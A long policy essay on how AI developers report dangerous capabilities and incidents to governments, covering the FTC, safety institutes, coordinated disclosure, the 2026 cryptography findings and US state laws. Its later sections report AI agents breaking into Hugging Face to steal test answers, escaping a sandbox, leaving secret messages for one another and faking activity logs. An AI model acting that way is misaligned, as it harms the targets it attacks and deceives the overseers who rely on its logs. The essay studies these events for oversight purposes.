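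One weakness of the FTC is that it usually obtains an order, not a fine, for a first deception. A company that breaks the order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation, and large companies have paid far more in total. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 over charges that it had broken the order, but seven years is a long delay in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

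The deception theory also treats candid companies worse than silent ones. A developer that made no promises can't be accused of breaking them, and one that expects to break a promise can weaken its framework first, as several developers did with their pledges to pause. The theory also doesn't fit the victims of the 2026 hacks very well, because an organisation whose network an agent enters may not have bought anything or believed any claim about safety.

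For such victims, the ban on unfair practices fits better. It covers substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits elsewhere. The FTC would still have to show an injury to consumers, which is difficult when an agent breaks in and takes little. A public interest law group made a related argument in September 2026, when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and accused it of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice", according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026).

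A deception claim may work best when a company breaks a promise to notify. Anthropic promised in 2024 to notify a US government entity about certain models. If a company left such a promise on its website but notified nobody, the FTC could bring a case without evaluating the model. To show that the company broke its promise, the FTC's lawyers would only need to establish that nobody had sent the notice. They would also have to persuade a court that the promise mattered to customers, and a judge might doubt that people choose a chatbot on that basis.

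### The FTC's 2026 investigation

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Walker reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack in July, so the hack cannot have prompted the investigation, though it may have widened its scope.

Two weeks later, on 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long. They asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Having both kinds of document suits a deception case, because investigators can compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew.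 A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said they concerned potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

On 26 October, the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. It said that people at other AI companies had also received demands, but did not name them. Anthropic was presenting its share sale to investors that day. The company has said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

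No safety institute has these powers. An executive can decline to answer a tester's questions, but can't refuse a valid demand from the FTC without a fight in court. Yet the subpoenas arrived three months after the first disclosures, long after the affected systems first needed repair. The FTC has roughly a thousand staff, mostly lawyers and economists, to cover competition and consumer protection across most of the US economy. If a developer told them that a new model could help a novice make a pathogen, they could do little to check the claim, and they have no laboratory or health service to alert. The FTC is much better placed to punish a company that failed to warn others.

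### The president's control of the FTC

Congress designed the FTC to have some independence from the White House. No more than three of its five commissioners may belong to the same party. By law, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without giving any of those reasons. NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies* quotes the dismissal letters, which called their service "inconsistent with my administration's priorities".

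Both commissioners sued. Bedoya resigned during the case, and a district court held that Slaughter could return to work, but the Supreme Court suspended that order while it considered the case. The Court ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion, and four other justices joined it in full (Mayer Brown, 2026). The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected FTC commissioners from dismissal at will.

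The Court reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power, for example when it files civil suits on behalf of the United States, and that Congress therefore can't shield the commissioners from the president. The FTC now has only two commissioners, both from Trump's party, according to the National Law Review. Roberts accepted that some offices Congress creates may hold no executive power. His examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. A body that only tested models and published its findings would have a better argument for protection than the FTC had, but the argument could still fail.

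The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force, so a developer that reports to the FTC should expect the White House to hear about it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies in October that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated.

Ferguson has also accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would be a "moat" against smaller competitors. A regulator with that view might interpret an alarming notice as lobbying. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the demand for testimony appears to confirm this. The evidence that the scrutiny is disproportionate is mixed, since OpenAI received a subpoena the same day and people at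 other companies received demands to testify.

### Independent of whom?

The table compares who controls these bodies. It adds the EU AI Office and METR.

| Body | Who chooses its leaders | Who can remove them | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The UK science and technology department | The department | UK taxpayers |
| CAISI | The US Commerce Department | The department | US taxpayers |
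| FTC | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, for any reason | Congress, partly from fees on company mergers |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The Commission, under EU staff rules | The EU budget |
| METR | Its own board | Its own board | Mainly donors |

None of the four public bodies depends on AI developers for funding, so all of them can reasonably claim to be independent of the companies. But their governments' interests complicate that claim. In 2025 the department that houses the UK institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about using AI in public services and attracting investment. The European Commission also wants to build up Europe's AI industry.

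Independence from government is weaker across the public sector. When the Commerce Department renamed its institute CAISI in 2025, it also gave it the task of resisting foreign governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and it didn't need a law to do so. A minister who wanted the UK institute to play down a finding would be embarrassed if the staff objected, but no statute guarantees the institute's independence.

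A tester's independence from government matters most when the government wants a model deployed. Suppose a defence ministry relies on a model that has crossed a red line. A tester that answers to the same cabinet can be competent to check the developer's evidence and still be under pressure to keep quiet. The EU's AI Office would be freer to speak about an American model because the US president can't dismiss its staff, although Washington can put pressure on the EU through trade. METR doesn't answer to any government, but it depends on companies for access to their models.

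### Should a tester be able to punish?

When the UK government launched its AI safety institute, it said the institute would not be a regulator. The main argument for separating testing from enforcement is that companies share more with people who can't fine them. OpenAI's decision to give the UK institute access to its unfinished safeguards supports this. The company's lawyers would have had good reason to object if the same officials could later have used any flaw they found as evidence against OpenAI.

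But companies can ignore advice they don't like. The public evidence so far shows them taking it when doing so caused fairly little disruption. Fixing two security flaws in a day takes little effort, and even rebuilding a set of filters is less disruptive than cancelling a product. OpenAI did halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model performed poorly in safety testing, but it made that decision itself. Neither the UK institute nor CAISI appears to have publicly stopped a major release against a developer's wishes. The AI Office also found voluntary cooperation inadequate and had to follow it with formal demands.

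A public body can have the power to obtain information without the power to punish, though both arguments assume the two go together. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, can subpoena records and inspect wreckage, but it can't fine an airline or ground its aircraft. It makes recommendations, and the Transportation Department must reply in writing within 90 days to those addressed to it. By the Board's count, recipients adopt about four-fifths of its recommendations.

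A safety institute could work in much the same way. It would have a legal right to test a model and see the developer's evidence, and the developer would have to respond to its findings by a deadline. A separate regulator would decide whether the response was good enough. This would address problems like Google's late delivery of Gemini 2.5 Pro, or a developer doing nothing after it hears about a serious weakness. Companies would be somewhat less candid, because a bad finding might reach the regulator.

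Companies will be less candid with an AI safety institute if they don't trust it to stay separate from the regulator. That trust would be hard to establish in the United States at present. The president can dismiss at will both the Commerce Secretary, who oversees CAISI, and the FTC's commissioners, so a developer has little reason to believe that what it tells CAISI will stay there.

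## Why tell national governments?

A national government can respond to a dangerous model in ways that an AI safety institute or a developer can't. An institute can confirm that a model is able to sabotage a water company, but it can't repair the company's equipment. A government runs public hospitals, benefits systems and military networks, and can patch those itself. A developer could warn private utilities and clinics, but a government's security and health agencies already have ways to do so. Its intelligence agencies can also try to find out whether a hostile group has stolen a model or is close to building one as capable, and its diplomats can negotiate treaties with other states on how such models are used.

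All of this takes time. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, argue that defenders can stay ahead of attackers only if the attackers don't yet know that a capability exists or can't get hold of a model that has it. Attackers learn of the capability from a public announcement, and they gain access through theft of the model, an open release or a rival's progress. A confidential notice lets a government use the time before both have happened, and a company that says nothing until launch day wastes most of that time.

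### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and drew up a plan for using that period. It covers dual-use capabilities, which pose a serious risk to security or public health even if they also have good uses. Their examples include helping non-experts to make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. They adapted the plan from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the computer security practice of telling a product's maker about a flaw privately and publishing it only after the maker has had time to fix it.

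The "finder" is whoever discovers the capability, often the developer but possibly a government tester, an independent researcher or an outside evaluator such as METR. The finder reports to a coordinator, a single office that collects reports and judges which ones are serious. It passes those to the "defenders", the organisations able to reduce the danger. For a biological threat, the main defender might be the US health department. If a model is slipping out of control, it may be the developer, which can shut the model down. The coordinator is only the minimum channel, so a company could also call an agency it already knows.

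The United States had parts of such a system in 2024, but O'Brien and colleagues identified four gaps in it:

- Evaluation: existing tests might miss dangerous capabilities, some tests could not easily be moved from one company's model to another's, and experts had not agreed on which capabilities were dangerous enough to report.
- Reporting: companies feared that officials would leak their secrets. A tester who got a model to work out classified nuclear information might commit a crime by receiving it. Employees who had signed non-disclosure agreements had no whistleblower protection, and no office had the clear job of taking voluntary reports.
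- Coordination: an executive order required some companies to send test results to the Commerce Department's export control bureau, but the bureau had neither the task nor the resources to pass them around government.
- Defence: no agency clearly owned some of the risks, especially new ones such as deceptive or autonomous models.

The plan does least about evaluation, because it assumes that the tests will improve. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a shorter version for Congress, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) warned that a new administration might scrap the executive order, so they wanted Congress to make reporting a legal duty. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

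The table shows what O'Brien and colleagues think each defender could do with a report.

| Defender | Possible responses |
|---|---|
| National government | Test similar models for the same capability; repair public systems; ask DNA synthesis companies to screen orders; make the developer guard its model better; gather intelligence on foreign programmes; alert other governments; tighten export controls |
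| Developer | Restrict access; pause development or release; secure the model against theft; lend experts and the model itself to the government |
| Computing provider | Protect stored models; keep records that help to verify compliance with reporting rules; refuse to host a dangerous model; disable a system that is spreading like a worm |
| Other companies and researchers | Improve the screening of DNA orders; use the model to find and patch flaws in infrastructure |

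Kraprayoon and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. They preferred to put it in the export control bureau, but also considered the US AI safety institute, partly because it isn't a regulator. For each type of risk, a lead agency would run a working group, and the most severe cases would go to the president and the National Security Council. They proposed a small office because they saw no immediate cause for concern in the models of 2024, and they expected Congress to enlarge it if better evidence of danger appeared. Anthropic's Mythos model and the cryptography findings of 2026 are such evidence.

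### From a test result to a repaired network

O'Brien and colleagues work through a hypothetical case:

1. Partway through training, a leading developer finds that its model is far better than earlier ones at discovering and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure.
2. The company tells the coordinator, which passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the lead agency for cyber threats.
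3. CISA repeats the evaluation, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council. The developer meanwhile tightens security around the model and limits its deployment.
4. The agencies responsible for sectors such as energy and water work with the developer, using the model to find flaws so that the owners can patch them. Policymakers also require developers to protect their models against theft.
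5. A year later, a hostile state builds a model with similar skills and attacks American infrastructure, with very little effect.

The company in this story gives notice during training, well before the EU's Code of Practice might require it. Kraprayoon and colleagues want capability reports as well as incident reports so that defenders can prevent the first incident.

This good outcome assumes, though, that system owners can repair the flaws within a year and that the adversary is about a year behind. Anthropic did something like the fourth step with Mythos, but it chose the participating organisations itself. A government coordinator might have known of vulnerable utilities that the company had never heard of.

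In a second scenario, someone improves an open-source tool for biological design so that it gives real help in designing pathogens. Nobody can take back a tool that people have already downloaded, so defenders can only track its progress and develop countermeasures.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

A real case in which the flaw was much harder to repair became public on 5 December 2026. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had made the discoveries "in recent months", while testing unreleased models. Both had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

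The companies withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long the government had to prepare or whether the companies were prompt.

Before the AI companies went public, the government assessed the findings with them and concluded that the findings posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to a statement that the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies issued on 2 December. The NSA protects classified American networks and also spies on foreign communications. That day it told the owners of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said that their findings did not affect these methods, which rest on different mathematics.

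The NSA also published guidance telling operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, and suggesting stronger versions of older ones as a stopgap for equipment they could not yet upgrade (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies endorsed the agency's call on the same day, which suggests that officials had prepared them for it.

Britain learned of the discovery from the United States. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the agency had heard about it through classified channels, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but gave no date for the briefing, so British officials may have had weeks to prepare or only hours.

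Unlike the hacking scenario, this problem can't be patched quickly, because organisations have to replace the vulnerable cryptography in equipment all over the world. Britain's target for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, and US agencies have until 2035 to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own deadline forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Delay does harm even if nobody can yet use the weaknesses, because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later, as the NSA warned, and new cryptography won't protect messages they have already intercepted.

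Two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third might soon do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that laboratories outside the United States also do such research. The one-year head start in the hypothetical case looks optimistic by comparison, and early notice is more valuable when replacement is slow.

### A muddled public warning

The private notice seems to have worked better than the public warning. On 30 November, two days before the NSA's announcement, Anthropic had published a different result, a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, after showing it to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. Many people could not tell which discovery the NSA meant.

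The NSA's language added to the confusion. It called the private discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026), on the same day that it joined other agencies in playing down any immediate danger. Both descriptions can be true of a serious weakness that few people know how to exploit. The British prime minister's office was clearer, describing the risk as serious but neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

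Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. By 5 December, a US official was assuring the public that "Bank accounts are not being drained", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The paper describes the companies' joint statement that day, and a matching one from the director of national intelligence, as an attempt to avoid repeating the chaos.

O'Brien and colleagues focus on giving defenders as much time as possible before the public finds out. The cryptography case suggests the company and the government should use some of that time to agree on what they will eventually say.

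### Which governments?

When a model enters a government's systems, the company should tell that government directly. Officials in Washington could not have closed the security hole in Australia's Medicare portal, however quickly OpenAI told them.

A dangerous capability has no single victim, so it makes sense for a developer to notify its own government first, which has legal authority over the company and can receive secrets securely. More than one government may qualify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so the British and American governments both have a good claim to be notified.

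The case for telling other governments is that their countries face the same danger. People all over the world use the cryptography that the two companies examined, but in their joint statement the companies mentioned telling only the US government. They could hardly have told every government whose people were at risk, because some would have been eager to use the weaknesses for spying. Telling nearly 200 governments would also have been close to publishing the weaknesses.

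Someone therefore has to choose, and a company is poorly placed to judge which foreign ministries can keep a secret. O'Brien and colleagues leave the choice to the government that receives the report. It could tell its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States), approach other countries one by one, or use a body such as the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons.

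This makes allies dependent on the first government's goodwill. When journalists asked Whitehouse who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he said those were questions for the NSA. Britain could tell its public that the danger was real but could not explain it. An ally that Washington chose not to brief would have been worse off, and under the 2024 proposal it would have had no right to complain.

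### A precedent from Chernobyl

States have accepted a duty to warn each other about another dangerous technology, nuclear power. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant set off radiation alarms and eventually realised that the contamination had come from abroad. Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening.

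Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another state's safety. The country where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply information that helps others limit the harm, such as the likely cause, the weather and the results of radiation monitoring. Each party must also name a point of contact available at all hours.

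Several of these terms would suit AI. The duty falls on the state even when a private company runs the plant, so a similar treaty could make the US government responsible for warning others about an American developer's model. A round-the-clock contact would have spared Australia the day-and-a-half delay before anyone opened OpenAI's email. But a state can only pass on what it knows, so the treaty would depend on a domestic law requiring companies to report to their government.

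The nuclear convention also had the advantage that radiation can be detected from other countries. Swedish instruments picked up signs of the accident that the Soviet Union had not reported, but no instrument in Stockholm can detect that a laboratory in California or Beijing has trained a dangerous model. Even when there is physical evidence, a government can deny an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant. Russia denied that an accident there was the source, and the convention has no penalty for failing to report one.

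News of an AI capability may show another state what is possible and where to look, whereas a warning about fallout doesn't help a neighbour to build a bomb. Nuclear weapons posed a similar difficulty, and the nuclear convention left notice of accidents involving them voluntary, although the five recognised nuclear powers said that they would give it. A binding AI treaty would probably be easiest to agree for incidents that have already crossed a border and hardest for capabilities that armies and spies want.

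On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that the UK would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 is a suitable forum because it includes the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. To match the nuclear convention, its members would have to agree on who must tell whom and how quickly. Otherwise, "disclosure" could just mean that companies publish reports as they do now.

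### A government that wants the capability

The agencies best able to understand a dangerous capability may also want to use it. Since 2021, for example, China has required technology companies to report newly discovered software flaws to a ministry within 48 hours. *Sleight of Hand* (Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, 2023) found that these reports reach the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency that conducts hacking operations abroad.

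American agencies have kept flaws secret too, and one such decision harmed hospitals in another country. The NSA reportedly used a weakness in Microsoft Windows for years, and warned the company only after losing control of its tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, but that May attackers used the leaked tool to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England.

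Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew about the cryptographic weaknesses. If it did, an earlier warning could have prevented a rushed and expensive replacement. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but he may not know everything the NSA knows. Soghoian offers no evidence that the agency knew, and only people with access to classified information could settle the question.

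The NSA told people to abandon the vulnerable methods, and an agency intent on exploiting them would have some reason not to give that advice. This is only partly reassuring, because replacing the methods will take years and the agency could read the traffic of anyone who is slow to switch.

The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Kraprayoon and colleagues list it among the existing arrangements that an early-warning system could build on. Soghoian thinks that it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover weaknesses in the mathematics of cryptography. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in these decisions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the government could give other countries credible signals that it won't turn a capability into a weapon, such as the annual declarations that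 states make under the Biological Weapons Convention. But nobody routinely verifies those declarations, so Soghoian's remedy seems stronger.

If the government is not told, civilian agencies cannot warn the hospitals. Withholding the information would also not stop the government from wanting these capabilities. The Pentagon had already sought unrestricted use of Anthropic's model before any of this happened. The danger is that a report will go only to people who gain from keeping it secret. A coordinator in a civilian department, with a duty to inform whoever can make repairs, would therefore be safer than one inside an intelligence agency.

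### How much secrecy helps?

Withholding the details of an attack is easy to defend because the operator of a website only needs to know what to replace.

The case for hiding the names of the affected algorithms is weaker. Naming them would show rival researchers where to look, but the information was already getting out. Soghoian describes how Filippo Valsorda, a respected cryptographic engineer, inferred from the methods the NSA wanted removed that the discovery might be a way to attack widely used "elliptic curve" cryptography without a quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was broken, though cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do. The government or its partners had briefed the internet company Cloudflare, and its head, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA,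 another common method, were affected.

A capable attacker can read those posts. A hospital's small IT department probably won't, and if it does, it might replace the wrong equipment first if the guesses are wrong. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptographic standards, could have given such organisations a clear answer, but it named no algorithms in its 3 December statement. Soghoian also understands that the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access if they speak.

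Anthropic published its other result, on post-quantum cryptography, and within days outside cryptographers had judged it interesting but no threat to anything in use. That result was less dangerous than the secret findings, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, independent experts could correct the alarm about the published work, while the public had to rely on officials who would not say what the secret findings were.

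### The unpublished White House framework

The US government has also been secretive about its rules for testing models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework for testing frontier systems, and officials completed it by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

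The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies for the records. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports the group's concern that the secrecy could hide manipulation and corruption. There was no public proof that it had.

On 9 September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They accepted that some passages might have to stay confidential, but wanted the standards and procedures made public. They also worried that sharing the framework only with the largest developers would entrench those companies. This concern had some basis, since officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan,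 2026).

The government responded to the lawsuit in mid-September by handing over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to Protect Democracy, declining to produce key documents despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

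The framework covers testing, not notices that a model has crossed a red line, so the dispute is indirect evidence of how far a company can trust a government with such a notice. A small developer that reports a dangerous capability can't know whether officials will treat it as they would treat OpenAI. If they restrict its model but not a larger rival's, neither the developer nor the public can check the decisions against a published standard.

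A related risk is that officials will use what they are told for political ends. In November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked officials at CAISI (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) to report informally to one of its offices (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). Such a channel would let political staff learn of an embarrassing test result early and press for a gentler version if they favoured the company. The report does not show that anyone has done so.

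Even an honest official may have mixed aims. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also chairs the president's AI task force. In his statement about the cryptography findings, he said cooperation between the companies and the government was essential to America's "commercial leadership" as well as its security. Those goals are usually compatible, but they would conflict if the safest course were to delay an American product while a foreign competitor went ahead.

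Publishing every notice would defeat its purpose, so oversight has to come from people who can see secret material and don't answer to the president. Congress's intelligence committees have members from both parties and already receive classified briefings. They could get a copy of each notice and, some months later, ask the agencies whom they had warned and what they had kept for themselves.

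## What does US law require companies to report?

No US law clearly required Anthropic and OpenAI to tell the government about the weaknesses they found in internet cryptography. Fischer and Presta concluded at the end of November 2026 that no federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its model has broken into someone else's computers. The binding reporting duties come from state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and their incident rules apply mainly after a model has hurt someone.

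Other laws require companies to report hacks, but the duty usually falls on the victim. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that a developer whose model escapes has no such duty to tell the public.

### Three state laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first of the three laws, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in September 2025. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes.

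Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies will report to the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, where a new office will administer the Act and can write detailed rules. Illinois followed in July with SB 315.

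| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million per violation |
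| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

The start date for Illinois is probably 1 January 2028, as given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Fischer and Presta give 2027, but Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators moved the date from 2027 to 2028.

The deadlines differ in length and in when they start. In California, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company in Illinois therefore has less room to argue that it was still investigating.

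California requires very little detail. The developer must give the date of the event, explain why it qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement", and say whether it involved internal use of a model. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the law doesn't require a root cause analysis. In an emergency, the developer must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

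The fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. California's apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no fine if they don't. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the fines.

California exempts the reports from public records requests, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised information about incidents. These annual reports could help companies learn from each other's incidents, but only those that meet the definition.

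Illinois, unlike California, requires independent auditors to assess whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law. Their report goes to the same two offices that receive incident reports. An auditor might find an incident that the company failed to report.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
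2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

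All three states define the term identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition that covered certain events giving demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. One such event was a model acting on its own without a user's request. The final Act uses California's definition.

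### Why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face hack

The first three categories clearly don't apply. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test, and nothing published suggests that anyone was injured. OpenAI did lose control of its models, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The hack was the kind of conduct that the definition of catastrophic risk describes, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

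That leaves deception, which has several conditions that must all be met. Arnold and Llerena examined them in July, soon after OpenAI's disclosure:

- **Deceptive techniques against the developer.** They thought this condition might be met because the models bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the models might simply have used every available means of solving the task, and nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether they had hidden what they were doing.
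- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The text is narrower than that. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that it was meant to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They considered this the hardest condition to meet, since the hack caused limited financial harm and no physical injury.

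The argument that the agents had deceived their developer became stronger in August, when METR and Redwood Research published their investigation. The agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Faking a log looks much more like deceiving a developer than finding a shortcut does. It was still debatable whether the condition about catastrophic risk was met. About 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, which could be evidence that a later swarm might do far more damage, but the law doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

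State officials didn't publicly assess the hack against these conditions. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that it "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Their conclusion is a reasonable reading of a narrow definition. But Snow spoke 16 days before the investigation came out, so he may not have known about the faked logs. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced a separate investigation into the hack.

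Under the deception category, a company has to report only if a model was deceiving it, which may take weeks of investigation to establish. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce this information, so a law shouldn't require a company to have it first. They would instead make companies report events that are unexpected, show advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, or reveal failures of safety and security.

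A company that decides an event doesn't qualify can say nothing, and the state may never learn of the decision. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Members of the public can also file reports, so a hacked company could alert the state itself if it knew that an AI developer was responsible. Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests.

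Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example through a model's autonomous behaviour or a serious failure of the developer's controls. Wiener is probably right, though OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed whether the hack increased that risk.

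### A model that crosses a threshold without causing harm

Reaching a capability threshold fits the definition less closely than the hack did. By late August 2026, OpenAI had said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused some internal work on the model while it strengthened security.

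None of the four categories covers that event. Astra had not hurt anyone by reaching the threshold, and being able to attack a network is not the same as deceiving a developer. OpenAI announced the crossing, but SB 53 did not require it to file an incident report or disclose the crossing right away.

In the findings at the start of SB 53, legislators wrote that timely incident reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that might threaten the public. Strangely, their definition of an incident leaves out the emergence of a capability.

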